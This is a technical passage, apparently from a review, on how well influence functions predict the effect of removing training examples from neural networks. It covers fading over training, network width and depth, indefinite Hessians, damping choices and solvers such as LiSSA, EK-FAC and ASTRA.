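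However, removing one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images subtracts 1/50,000 of its loss from the average, and this experiment subtracted 500 times as much. The example's total weight became negative, so training pushed the network to get it wrong. A larger change in weight should make the linear approximation fail sooner, so the curves probably understate how long an estimate for a single removal would stay accurate.

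### Correcting errors in a few steps

If the estimates are accurate only for a short time, they should still be useful for changes that take a short time. Schioppa and colleagues tested this by using influential examples to correct a model's mistakes. For each misclassified test example, they tried two methods:

- They took the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example, and fine-tuned on them.
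- They took the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction and fine-tuned on them with their labels unchanged.

Both methods took at most 50 steps and still included the ordinary training loss. The baseline relabelled random training examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. Side effects were checked by counting how many predictions on 50 other examples stayed the same.

Both methods corrected far more of BERT's mistakes than the baseline did. The results for the ResNet were much weaker. Relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average and reduced the number of steps by 6%. Fine-tuning on the opposing examples did not work, because only 54% of them had the desired label. Schioppa and colleagues suspect that the ResNet gained less because its influence estimates were less accurate to begin with.

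Most labels in these datasets were already right, so the relabelling usually made correct data wrong. An appendix has a more realistic test on Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The researchers collected 14 misclassified comments, each paired with a highly influential training comment that they judged to have the wrong label. When they corrected that label, the prediction changed after 3.0 steps on average, and 98.1% of the other predictions stayed the same. When they shuffled the pairs, it took 5.1 steps and 96.3% stayed the same. The sample is small and hand-picked, but the result is in the expected direction.

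These experiments support using influence estimates to choose data for brief fine-tuning, at least in BERT. They do not show that influence functions work better than simpler ways of finding related examples, such as text similarity, because the baselines were random or shuffled. They also provide little evidence about whether an example caused the original mistake, because fine-tuning on a relabelled example can correct a prediction even if the model would have made the same mistake without seeing that example.

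### Limits on distance and limits on time

Schioppa and colleagues agree with Bae and colleagues that influence estimates should not be judged against retraining from scratch. Both groups take an estimate to describe a local change to a trained model. The PBRF keeps the change local by penalising movement in the parameters and in the predictions on the training data. Schioppa and colleagues instead train the model normally on the reweighted loss, but for a limited number of steps.

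These limits can have similar effects. Bae and colleagues had noted that stopping early resembles a penalty on distance when the loss is quadratic. Along directions with little curvature, T steps with learning rate η move the parameters about as far as a damping constant of 1/(ηT) would allow. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of training time. The correction experiments used a learning rate of 0.001, so 50 steps added as much to the sum of learning rates as 5,000 steps of BERT's original training.

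The difference matters more over a long run. The PBRF doesn't depend on how long the model is trained afterwards, and its penalties prevent the drift. This is probably why Bae and colleagues found very small linearization errors while Schioppa and colleagues blame the linear approximation. A short fine-tuning run is the more natural reference for a developer about to continue training, because the developer might actually do one. The PBRF is better suited to studying a model whose training is over.

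Schioppa and colleagues also object that the PBRF argument "relies crucially on the convexity assumption", and say their own theory covers Hessians with negative eigenvalues. The objection is too strong, because the PBRF requires the loss to be convex only in the network's outputs.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has studied fading both in the accuracy of influence predictions and in the effect of the examples themselves. Schioppa and colleagues write that "influence fades", but in their experiments the accuracy of the prediction faded while the difference between the parameters grew. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports that a single example injected during pre-training had a large effect on the injected text fifty steps later but no detectable effect at the end of training. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) reports that the influence of examples early in training correlates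 only weakly with their influence later on. Even an accurate influence score therefore describes a particular moment in training.

The best recent evidence comes from *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, in which Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested predictions made by unrolled differentiation. They removed an example from one training step, replayed the rest of training and compared the change in loss with the prediction. The predictions ranked the examples almost perfectly when the removal came just before the end of training, and worse when many steps remained. They were also more accurate at lower learning rates. For a perceptron trained on MNIST, the Spearman correlation over the whole run was 0.21 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.79 at 0.00001. For Llama 3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, it was 0.28 at 0.000006 and 0.67 at 0.0000005.

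Deng and colleagues also found an error unrelated to drift. Most estimates assume SGD, but engineers usually train with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step and carries information from earlier steps. A formula that followed AdamW's updates raised the correlation for GPT-2 from 0.43 to 0.83 at one learning rate. This mismatch may partly explain why the correlation faded so quickly for BERT, which Schioppa and colleagues had trained with the closely related optimizer Adam. When they fine-tuned BERT with SGD instead, the correlation faded more slowly. Rescaling the gradients to account for Adam made their predictions worse, but this did not follow the optimizer from step to step.

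The main evidence that influence estimates don't inevitably fade comes from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). It computes the exact derivative of the final model's output with respect to each example's weight, using unrolled differentiation with the random choices fixed. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data, the LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B on instruction data. A first-order prediction can therefore hold for an entire training run, which contradicts Schioppa and colleagues' general claim that influence methods work only for a limited number of steps. The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures are not smooth, though researchers can often construct a smooth version.

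In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to language models learning arithmetic from scratch and found that the estimates again held only for a short stretch of training. They differentiated through short stretches of training, removed random 1% subsets and retrained from the same checkpoint. The table gives the LDS for their 86-million-parameter model.

| Training steps | Text blocks per step | LDS |
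|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

Lee and colleagues do not name either the number of steps or the batch size as the main cause, because the two vary together across their experiments. A larger model, with 152 million parameters, had a median LDS between 0.86 and 0.99 in each of four 100-step stretches.

Over the full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is too large for a standard 32-bit floating-point number, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the size of the derivative stopped the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, and with 12 subsets each, neither could be distinguished from chance. Increasing a constant that smooths the optimizer's updates did not solve the problem either, because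 the models with strong smoothing never learned the arithmetic.

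## Do deeper and wider networks give worse estimates?

Influence estimates have often agreed least with retraining in the largest networks, which suggests that size itself may be the problem. Comparing architectures such as ResNet50 and LeNet cannot test this, because they differ in much more than their number of layers. Three studies varied the width (the number of neurons in each layer) and depth (the number of layers) of one simple type of network, and each reached a different conclusion.

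| | Basu and colleagues | Epifano and colleagues | Bae and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Iris | Iris | A tenth of MNIST |
| Examples removed | Top 16.6% by influence | 40 with the highest loss | 20 at random |
| Layers retrained | All | Last only | All |
| Measure | Spearman correlation with retraining | Spearman correlation with retraining | Distance between outputs |
| Effect of more width | Worse | None significant | Smaller linearization error |
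| Effect of more depth | Worse | None significant | No strong effect |

### Two versions of the Iris experiment

Basu and colleagues used the exact Hessian for the Iris networks, so any errors in the estimates did not come from an approximate solver. They trained each network for 60,000 steps of gradient descent on the full dataset, so batch order added no noise. They then removed one training flower at a time, continued training for 7,500 steps, and measured the change in loss on the test flower with the highest loss.

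As the width rose from 8 to 50 neurons, the Spearman correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell as depth increased, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose. The predicted sizes of the parameter changes were especially inaccurate in networks with more than five layers. The pattern was the same for the smooth activation function tanh and for ReLU.

Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 neurons, in a network with four inputs, three classes and one hidden layer, increases the number of parameters from 67 to 403. Iris has 150 flowers, so only the wide network has more parameters than examples. Basu and colleagues blame this over-parameterisation for the decline.

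The evidence for the decline is weaker than it looks. Each figure is based on only 25 flowers, the top 16.6% of 150, and with so few pairs a gap between 0.82 and 0.56 could arise by chance about one time in twelve. The steady decline across several widths makes chance a less likely explanation, but the experiment used the same single test flower for every network.

Epifano and colleagues varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with five neurons per layer, repeating the experiment 50 times at each size. They found no significant effect of width or depth (p > 0.5 in every case) using an analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance.

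But after removing a flower, they retrained only the last layer and computed the influence estimates from its gradients alone. If the earlier layers are fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression on their features. Its loss is convex, and influence estimates are known to work well for convex losses at any size. The result therefore does not contradict the claim that estimates get worse when the whole network can change.

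The paper is also inconsistent. Besides ordinary networks, Epifano and colleagues tested Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. In a figure caption, they write that the estimates for Bayesian networks were significantly better than the others in almost all cases, but then that they found no significant difference between any of the model types in a statistical test. They also report in the main text that the largest eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth, but in another caption that it did not differ. This weakens their argument that the eigenvalue rises without harming the estimates.

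Their experiments on larger networks gave a different result. Over ten repetitions on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply in LeNet and VGG13. Bayesian versions of the large networks did not help. These networks differ in type as well as size, so the decline is no better evidence about depth or width than the earlier comparison of architectures.

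### What a distance between outputs can show

Bae and colleagues covered a much larger range of sizes. They trained perceptrons with two hidden layers of 16 to 8,192 neurons, and perceptrons with 1 to 15 layers of 1,024 neurons. They chose the learning rate separately for each network. Linearization error fell as width increased. They found no strong relationship between depth and any of the five parts of the mismatch, and they contrast this with the result on Iris.

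The two results can both be true because they use different measures. The correlation on Iris compares influence estimates with retraining from the trained parameters, so the proximity and non-convergence gaps can lower it, but the warm-start gap cannot. Linearization error includes neither the proximity gap nor the non-convergence gap. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, a 2025 paper, lists non-convergence as a large source of error. If either gap grows with network size, the correlation can fall while the linear approximation improves.

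The distance between the estimated and true changes can also shrink without the estimates getting better. If removing an example changes a narrow network's outputs by 0.10 and the estimate is off by 0.02, the error is 20% of the change. If the change in a wider network is 0.01 and the estimate is off by 0.01, the error has halved but is now as large as the change itself, so the estimate is useless. To rule this out, a researcher would have to divide the error by the size of the true change, or report a correlation at each width.

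### Why wide networks behave more linearly

There is a theoretical reason to expect linearization error to fall with width. Consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ σ(wᵣ·x)

Here wᵣ holds the input weights of neuron r, aᵣ is its output weight, and σ is the activation function. The factor 1/√m keeps the output from growing too large when there are many neurons.

Suppose training has to change the output by an amount c. If the change is spread across all m neurons, each neuron's input wᵣ·x needs to move by only about c/√m. Adding up m such changes, each multiplied by 1/√m, gives c. If σ is smooth, the curved part of each neuron's response is proportional to the square of the movement, c²/m. Summing these with the same factor gives about c²/√m. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the curved part of the change but leaves the linear part at c. ReLU has no curvature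 except at zero, but the argument is similar because a smaller fraction of neurons' inputs cross zero when each one moves less.

In a very wide network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights hardly changes during training. The network therefore behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights, which is a linear regression with one feature per weight. This model depends on the data only through the dot products between the gradients of pairs of examples, which make up the neural tangent kernel.

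Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, used this theory to study the effect of removing an example from networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. They trained only the input weights, using squared loss with a penalty on the distance from the initial weights. They proved that making the network wide enough brings its predictions arbitrarily close to those of a regression with the kernel. The effect of removing one example also becomes arbitrarily close to its effect in the kernel regression, where an exact formula gives it without retraining.

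They compared this formula with actual retraining on pairs of classes from MNIST (7s and 9s) and CIFAR-10 (cars and planes), with 5,000 training images each. The table gives the correlations over the 40 most influential images.

| Neurons | MNIST, Pearson | MNIST, Spearman | CIFAR-10, Pearson | CIFAR-10, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.977 | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.858 |
| 20,000 | 0.980 | 0.953 | 0.981 | 0.867 |
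| 40,000 | 0.987 | 0.957 | 0.990 | 0.915 |
| 80,000 | 0.996 | 0.973 | 0.996 | 0.961 |

Agreement improves at every step, as the theory predicts, and is already good at 10,000 neurons. But for 5,000 images, the theorem requires a width of more than 10¹⁸, even with the strongest penalty it allows and ignoring constants. It also covers only networks with one hidden layer, and Zhang and Zhang leave deeper and convolutional networks to future work.

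### Why the usual formula can still fail

The predictions in this table do not use the usual influence formula, which contains an inverse Hessian. Zhang and Zhang analysed that formula separately and found that it can be badly wrong even in an infinitely wide network.

This happens because the formula uses the model's error on an example after training on it, while the true effect of removing the example depends on the error the model would make without having seen it. In the example of the mean, the model misses the 10 by 6 after training on it and by 8 without it, so the estimated shift was 6/8 of the true one. A very wide network with a weak penalty can fit almost any training example nearly perfectly. The influence estimate is then close to zero because the error is, even if the network would have got that example badly wrong without seeing it.

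Zhang and Zhang prove that the formula misses at least a fraction k/(k + μ) of the true effect, apart from a small correction, where μ is the strength of the penalty and k is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training data. If μ is a ninth of k, the estimate captures at most about a tenth of the effect. When they varied μ from 1/16 to 16, the measured errors followed this bound well.

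This theorem alone does not imply a low correlation, because estimates that were all too small by the same factor would still rank the examples correctly. But the factor varies, and Zhang and Zhang found larger errors for images with few similar neighbours in the data. The formula therefore tends to rank unusual examples too low, which are often the ones people most want to find.

This may explain part of the result on Iris. A network with more parameters than examples can fit each flower almost separately, unless weight decay prevents it. For a network with one hidden layer of five neurons, Basu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. If the wider networks also fitted individual flowers more closely, the usual formula would have become less accurate even as the networks became more linear.

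A change to the formula can correct this error when the model is linear and the loss is squared. In *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, Sun and Valaee (2026) use the Hessian of the loss without the removed data. In the example of the mean, removing the 10 lowers the curvature from 2 to 1.5, so the estimated shift becomes −12/1.5 × 1/4 = −2, which is exact. Sun and Valaee note that the ordinary Hessian can replace this one when the removed fraction is small. In a wide network with a weak penalty, this shortcut is risky even for a single example, because that example may supply nearly all the curvature in some direction.

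They also rewrite the calculation so that the amount of computation depends on the number of training examples instead of parameters, which makes it possible to handle infinitely wide networks. This requires a matrix with one row and one column for each output of each example. With 60,000 images and ten classes, it would have 360 billion entries. The method is also limited to networks that stay close to their linear approximation throughout training, and networks of ordinary width often do not.

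### Evidence from larger models

Recent work at larger scale has not varied width and depth separately. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on up to 1.3 billion tokens (pieces of text) and the larger GPT-2 medium on up to 5.6 billion. The examples with the highest influence scores were relevant on average, but the degree and kind of relevance varied with the scale of the model. The larger model also had more training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from that of data. The study also did not test whether the scores predicted the effect of removing examples.

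*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) asks whether scores from a small model can replace those from a large one. The researchers computed scores on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with models of several sizes, using TRAK, a method based on influence functions. They then used the LDS to measure how well each set of scores predicted the largest model's outputs. They conclude that data influences models consistently across scale. If so, small models could provide the scores with much less compute, but the result does not establish whether a large model's own scores are worse than a small model's.

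There is good evidence that first-order prediction can work in large networks. Ilyas and Engstrom computed exact derivatives for Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters, and got an LDS of 0.97. If influence estimates do get worse as networks grow, the formula's assumptions or the way people compute it are more likely causes than size itself.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

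The Iris result differs from that of Bae and colleagues largely because the two studies measured different things. The two Iris experiments also used different procedures, and no one has established whether the original decline would still appear over 50 repetitions with the whole network retrained. The effect of depth is the most uncertain, because the theory of wide networks gives no reason to expect deeper networks to be more linear.

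A decisive experiment would train perceptrons on a tenth of MNIST, varying width at a fixed depth and depth at a fixed width. Every network would have the same weight decay and reach the same training loss. The experimenters would remove the same 50 images from each network's training set and compute influence estimates over all the layers. They would compare the estimates with cold-start retraining averaged over many seeds, with two-stage retraining and with the PBRF, and report the correlation and the error relative to the size of the true effect. They would also split the retraining runs into two halves and correlate the average effects from each, to measure how much noise limits the correlation.

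The possible explanations predict different results:

- If larger networks are only noisier, the correlation between the two halves will fall with size too.
- If the gaps grow with size, the estimates will keep matching the PBRF but not cold-start retraining.
- If the first-order approximation gets worse, the match with the PBRF will decline as well.
- If the cause is that larger networks fit each example more closely, using the Hessian without the removed image should recover much of the lost accuracy.

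With ten network sizes, 50 removals and 100 seeds, cold-start retraining alone would take 51,000 training runs, including those on the full dataset. That many runs is feasible for small perceptrons but not for networks the size of ResNet50. A similar test on those would probably have to remove groups of images instead of single ones.

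## Indefinite Hessians and the choice of damping

If influence estimates get worse in larger networks, the Hessian is a likely reason, because the formula inverts it. In a deep network, the loss typically rises steeply in a few directions, is nearly flat in most others, and may curve downwards in some, in which case the Hessian has both positive and negative eigenvalues and is called indefinite. Damping makes such a matrix safe to invert, but the choice of damping constant can change an influence estimate several-fold and even reverse its sign.

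### Why trained networks have flat and negative directions

Many directions in parameter space are flat because the training data cannot determine every parameter. Each output on each training example adds at most one direction of curvature to the Gauss-Newton Hessian. With 10,000 images in ten classes, there are at most 100,000 such directions, so for a network with a million parameters, this matrix has no curvature in at least 900,000 directions. *LoRIF* cites several measurements of real networks in which a few eigenvalues were large and most were near zero.

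Parameters can also compensate for one another. Take a network with two weights whose output is w₁w₂x, a simplified version of an example from Hong and colleagues. If its only training example has x = 1 and a target of 1, the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The table gives the curvature at two points in training.

| Weights | Output | Hessian, both weights rise | Hessian, one rises and one falls | Gauss-Newton, both weights rise | Gauss-Newton, one rises and one falls |
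|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 (partly trained) | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| w₁ = w₂ = 1 (converged) | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

At convergence, the loss is flat when one weight rises and the other falls, because their product stays almost the same. Halfway through training, the loss curves downwards when both weights rise together, because each weight multiplies the effect of the other and the loss falls faster as they grow.

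The negative eigenvalue comes from the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton approximation leaves out. This part is zero when the model fits every training example perfectly, and according to Hong and colleagues it is negligible in networks wide enough to behave linearly. In ReLU networks, it is zero for two parameters in the same layer but can be large for parameters in different layers, as in the example.

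The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at a strict local minimum, so a negative eigenvalue means that training stopped somewhere else. Negative eigenvalues are not always small in magnitude. For example, Schioppa and colleagues measured one of about −5 in their image network.

### An influence estimate as a sum over directions

The eigenvectors of the Hessian let us split an influence estimate into one term per direction. Let hⱼ be the eigenvalue of direction vⱼ, and let cⱼ be the gradient on the test example along vⱼ times the gradient on the training example along vⱼ. With damping constant λ, the estimated change in test loss after removing the training example is

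(1/N) Σ cⱼ / (hⱼ + λ)

Dividing by hⱼ makes the term small in sharply curved directions, but in nearly flat ones, where hⱼ is close to zero, it turns a tiny gradient product into a large term. A negative eigenvalue reverses the term's sign. The formula solves for the point where the slope is zero again, and along a direction where the loss curves downward, that point is a peak, which training would move away from.

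Suppose a network's Hessian has eigenvalues 10, 0.1 and −0.02, and the gradient products along the corresponding eigenvectors are 5, −0.1 and 0.02. The table leaves out the factor 1/N. Its last column sets the negative eigenvalue to 0, as a simple stand-in for the Gauss-Newton Hessian.

| Damping | Term for eigenvalue 10 | Term for 0.1 | Term for −0.02 | Sum | Sum with −0.02 set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
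| 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.91 | −2.00 | −2.41 | 1.59 |
| 0.03 | 0.50 | −0.77 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The training example looks strongly harmful with damping of 0.01, meaning the estimate predicts that removing it would lower the test loss, but strongly helpful with damping of 0.03. Almost all of the change comes from the direction with the smallest gradient product, because its eigenvalue plus damping goes from −0.01 to 0.01. At a damping of 0.02, the estimate would be infinite.

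Damping multiplies each undamped term by hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ). This barely changes terms whose curvature is much larger than λ and nearly removes those whose curvature is much smaller. As λ grows beyond every eigenvalue, the estimate uses less curvature information and approaches the dot product of the two gradients divided by λ. Offsetting an eigenvalue of −5 would require λ to exceed 5, which would leave little curvature information in most directions.

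### What the Gauss-Newton Hessian repairs

Replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian removes the sign reversals, and the estimates in the last column of the table are all positive. But the estimate falls from 1.59 to 0.40 when damping rises from 0.01 to 0.03, so the choice of damping still matters.

Substituting the Gauss-Newton Hessian is only roughly the same as setting negative eigenvalues to 0. In the partly trained network with two weights, it changed the eigenvalue −0.5 to 1 and 1.5 to 0, so it lost a direction of real upward curvature. Hong and colleagues point out that the discarded part of the Hessian can hold useful information. People who train networks prefer the Gauss-Newton version because it is stable, but that doesn't show it is good enough for influence functions.

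An eigenvalue of exactly 0 is also unrealistic in this calculation because, with the usual losses, a training example whose gradient has a component along some direction adds a little Gauss-Newton curvature in that direction. Exactly flat directions therefore contribute nothing to the estimate, and the sensitivity comes from nearly flat ones.

### Weight decay and damping

Weight decay and damping both add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, but weight decay also changes the model and what happens when we retrain it. In the example of the mean, the curvature is 2. Adding a penalty of θ² to the loss or a damping constant of 2 to the estimate raises the curvature in the formula to 4. The table compares the effect of removing the 10 while keeping the weight on each remaining number at 1/4.

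| Setting | Trained θ | True change | Estimated change | Estimate as a share of the true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | −2.00 | −1.50 | 75% |
| Weight decay | 2 | −1.14 | −1.00 | 88% |
| Damping | 4 | −2.00 | −0.75 | 38% |

Weight decay improves the estimate because the penalty also limits how far retraining moves the parameters, whereas damping shrinks the estimate without affecting the retrained model. The Hessian in this model was already well behaved, so damping could only make the estimate worse.

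Basu and colleagues compared two Iris networks and found Spearman correlations of 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it, but the networks also differed in damping. Without weight decay, the Hessian had a zero eigenvalue, so they added damping of 0.001 to make it invertible. With so little damping, the formula can multiply a gradient along a flat direction by up to 1,000. In this network, the sizes of the estimated parameter changes were much further from those produced by retraining than in the network with weight decay.

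This comparison changes the trained network, the retraining and the damping together. It shows that estimates can be poor in an unregularised network at a damping of 0.001, but more damping might have recovered some of the accuracy. Some larger image classifiers did better without weight decay, which also suggests that weight decay does not always help.

Bae and colleagues varied weight decay and damping separately in a perceptron trained on a tenth of MNIST. More weight decay reduced all five parts of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. They attribute this to the training loss behaving more like a strictly convex function. More damping reduced the solver error, because a better-conditioned problem takes fewer steps to solve. It also reduced the linearization error, because the parameters moved less, but it increased the proximity gap, which is the part of the mismatch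 that damping creates.

More damping therefore makes the estimates match the PBRF better but may make them match retraining worse. The better match to the PBRF is weaker evidence than it seems, because strong damping also reduces the distance between outputs by shrinking both the estimated change and the PBRF's change towards zero.

### How solvers add damping of their own

Researchers usually approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector v, such as the gradient on the test example, in one of three ways.

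Conjugate gradient computes the inverse-Hessian-vector product by solving (G + λI)x = v for x, where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and λ is the damping. It improves a guess step by step, choosing each new direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. It needs accurate Hessian-vector products, so it works poorly when each step uses only a small batch of data.

**LiSSA.** This method was built for small batches. Starting from zero, it repeats the update

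x ← x + α(v − (G + λI)x)

with a fresh batch of data at each step to approximate G. This is gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function whose lowest point is the answer. The step size α has to be smaller than about 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, or the steepest direction makes the calculation diverge. With steps that small, the nearly flat directions converge very slowly.

LiSSA can take thousands of steps. If it stops after J steps, the component along a direction with eigenvalue h has reached only the fraction 1 − (1 − α(h + λ))ᴶ of its final value. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* derives an approximation in which stopping after J steps is like adding 1/(αJ) to the damping constant.

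The earlier network with three directions has eigenvalues of 10, 0.1 and 0 and a damping constant of 0.01. With a step size of 0.05, LiSSA converges to an estimate of 1.59.

| Steps | Estimate when LiSSA stops | Approximate total damping | Exact estimate at that damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 1.58 | 0.012 | 1.27 |

The approximation is rough, but it explains why the estimate after 1,000 steps is a quarter of the converged one. A researcher who reports damping of 0.01 but stops after 1,000 steps has in effect used about 0.03. Two studies can report the same damping constant and compute different quantities if their step sizes or numbers of steps differ.

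LiSSA may not converge when the Hessian is indefinite. For example, with an eigenvalue of −0.02 and damping of 0.01, each step multiplies the error along its eigenvector by 1.0005, so the error grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

**EK-FAC** avoids iteration by assuming a simpler structure for G. It ignores curvature between layers, and within a layer it treats the inputs as independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. A layer of GPT2-small with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its full block of the Hessian has about 5.6 trillion entries. Under these assumptions, two matrices with about 10 million entries in total are enough to approximate that block.

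K-FAC, the older version without the eigenvalue correction, multiplies average squared inputs by average squared gradients, which can be badly wrong when the two are related. Suppose a layer has one weight. On half of the examples its input is 2 and its gradient is 0, and on the other half the values are swapped. The true curvature is the average of the products of the squares, which is 0, but K-FAC gives 2 × 2 = 4 and so treats a flat direction as curved. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each of K-FAC's directions, which gives the right answer here, but it cannot correct the directions themselves.

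### Do more accurate inverses give better estimates?

Early evidence suggested that the solver mattered little. Basu and colleagues found that, on Iris, estimates from a stochastic solver had only marginally lower correlations than those from the exact Hessian, although the difference grew with network depth. In tests by Bae and colleagues, solver error was far smaller than the largest gaps.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, which introduces the ASTRA solver. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC solution and improves it with LiSSA-style steps, using EK-FAC's curvature estimate to rescale each step so that steep and flat directions converge at more similar speeds. If that estimate were exact, one full step would give the exact solution. ASTRA usually converged within 200 steps.

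The researchers compared ASTRA with EK-FAC at the same damping on perceptrons, an image network (ResNet-9) and GPT-2, measuring the LDS with models retrained on random halves of the data. Influence functions with ASTRA reached an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the scores of several trained models often raised this to 0.6. On ResNet-9, the averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. The gain was largest there, probably because EK-FAC needs two further assumptions for convolutional layers.

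This result suggests that some of the failure of influence functions in deep networks was arithmetic error. The estimates still disagree with retraining, since 0.6 is well below 1. On FashionMNIST, most of the improvement appeared only after averaging over models, and the researchers suggest that randomness in training was the main obstacle there.

Hong and colleagues tested the same idea in a more controlled way. They trained small perceptrons on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each with 64 pixels, and varied the length of training, the depth and the width. They compared the Gauss-Newton Hessian with progressively less accurate approximations, first versions that ignore curvature between layers and then K-FAC and EK-FAC. Better approximations consistently gave better influence scores. K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of the approximation error and most of the loss in score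 quality. The experiment covers only one small dataset and one simple type of network, but its results agree with ASTRA's on larger ones.

Another ASTRA experiment used MNIST and FashionMNIST with damping of only 0.0001. The researchers kept just the part of the estimate along directions with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The LDS was much worse when they kept only the steep directions. As LiSSA ran longer, the steep directions converged first, and the LDS kept rising as the flatter ones converged.

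This is evidence against treating nearly flat directions as noise, and it conflicts with the advice of Schioppa and colleagues to keep only the eigenvalues with the largest absolute values. The result and the advice may be partly compatible, because Schioppa and colleagues worked with an indefinite Hessian, while the ASTRA experiment used the Gauss-Newton version, whose eigenvalues are never negative.

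In an experiment on GPT2-small, *LoRIF* produced estimates nearly as good as full ones using the measured curvature of only a small fraction of directions. It kept the other directions but set their curvature to zero, so their gradient products were divided by the damping constant alone. The experiment shows that the exact eigenvalues of flat directions matter little once damping is present, but it doesn't show that those directions can be discarded.

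### Choosing the damping constant

Too little damping magnifies errors, and too much discards any real information in the flat directions. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice matters for a perceptron on MNIST, a ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR-10 and GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. For influence functions computed with conjugate gradient, raising the damping constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The best values differed between datasets and models. As damping increased, the LDS often rose to a single peak and then fell.

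TRAK compresses gradients to fewer dimensions before inverting a matrix. Keeping more dimensions should preserve more information, but it had made the scores worse. Wang and colleagues found that this happened when damping was too low. More dimensions bring the matrix closer to being singular, so it needs more damping. With suitable damping, keeping more dimensions improved the scores.

Choosing the damping constant by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest LDS requires retraining the model on many subsets of the data. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues derived an indicator for selecting the value. They replaced the Spearman correlation in the LDS with Pearson's, which changes smoothly with damping, and considered all subsets of a given size instead of a random sample. This let them study the slope of the score as damping changes. They report that the procedure worked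 for several versions of influence functions on standard benchmarks.

Another option is to derive the damping constant from the training run. The ASTRA experiments took it from SOURCE, a method that approximates unrolled differentiation by dividing training into a few segments. For a segment of K steps with average learning rate η, SOURCE implies damping of 1/(ηK), the same constant that describes a short fine-tuning run. Stopping LiSSA early adds the same damping, because LiSSA's update has the same form as the update that tracks an example's effect through SGD training.

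The rule gives quite different damping values for different runs. For a perceptron trained on MNIST for 20 epochs, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* used 0.0052. For the same architecture trained on FashionMNIST for three epochs, at a third of the learning rate, it used 0.10. These values worked well without tuning, but that does not show they were the best ones.

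### Influence functions without an inverse

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) argues that the classical formula is undefined for deep networks because their Hessians are not invertible. It instead makes many small random changes to the trained parameters and records the losses on the training example and the test example after each change. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, they depend on the parameters in similar ways. The influence score is, up to sign, the covariance between the two losses.

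The random changes follow a probability distribution that favours parameters with a low training loss and stays close to the trained model. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, give its form, in which the probability of parameters θ is proportional to

exp(−β × training loss) × exp(−(γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²)

Here β sets how strongly the distribution favours low losses, and γ sets how tightly it is concentrated around the trained parameters θ̂. The sampling method is a version of stochastic gradient descent with added noise.

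With one parameter and curvature h, the distribution is approximately a bell curve with variance 1/(βh + γ). If the losses on the two examples have slopes g and g′, their covariance is about gg′/(βh + γ). Up to a constant factor, this is the classical estimate with damping γ/β. Lyons Keenan and colleagues give the same result for many parameters. Bayesian influence functions therefore avoid inverting the Hessian but still require a choice of damping, made through γ.

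Bayesian influence functions, which replace the inverse Hessian with a covariance over sampled parameters, handle negative curvature better than classical ones. A loss that is never negative cannot keep falling forever, so the sampling distribution is well defined even when the damping γ is too small to offset a negative eigenvalue. The samples then spread until the loss rises again, and the covariance stays finite where the classical formula could divide by zero.

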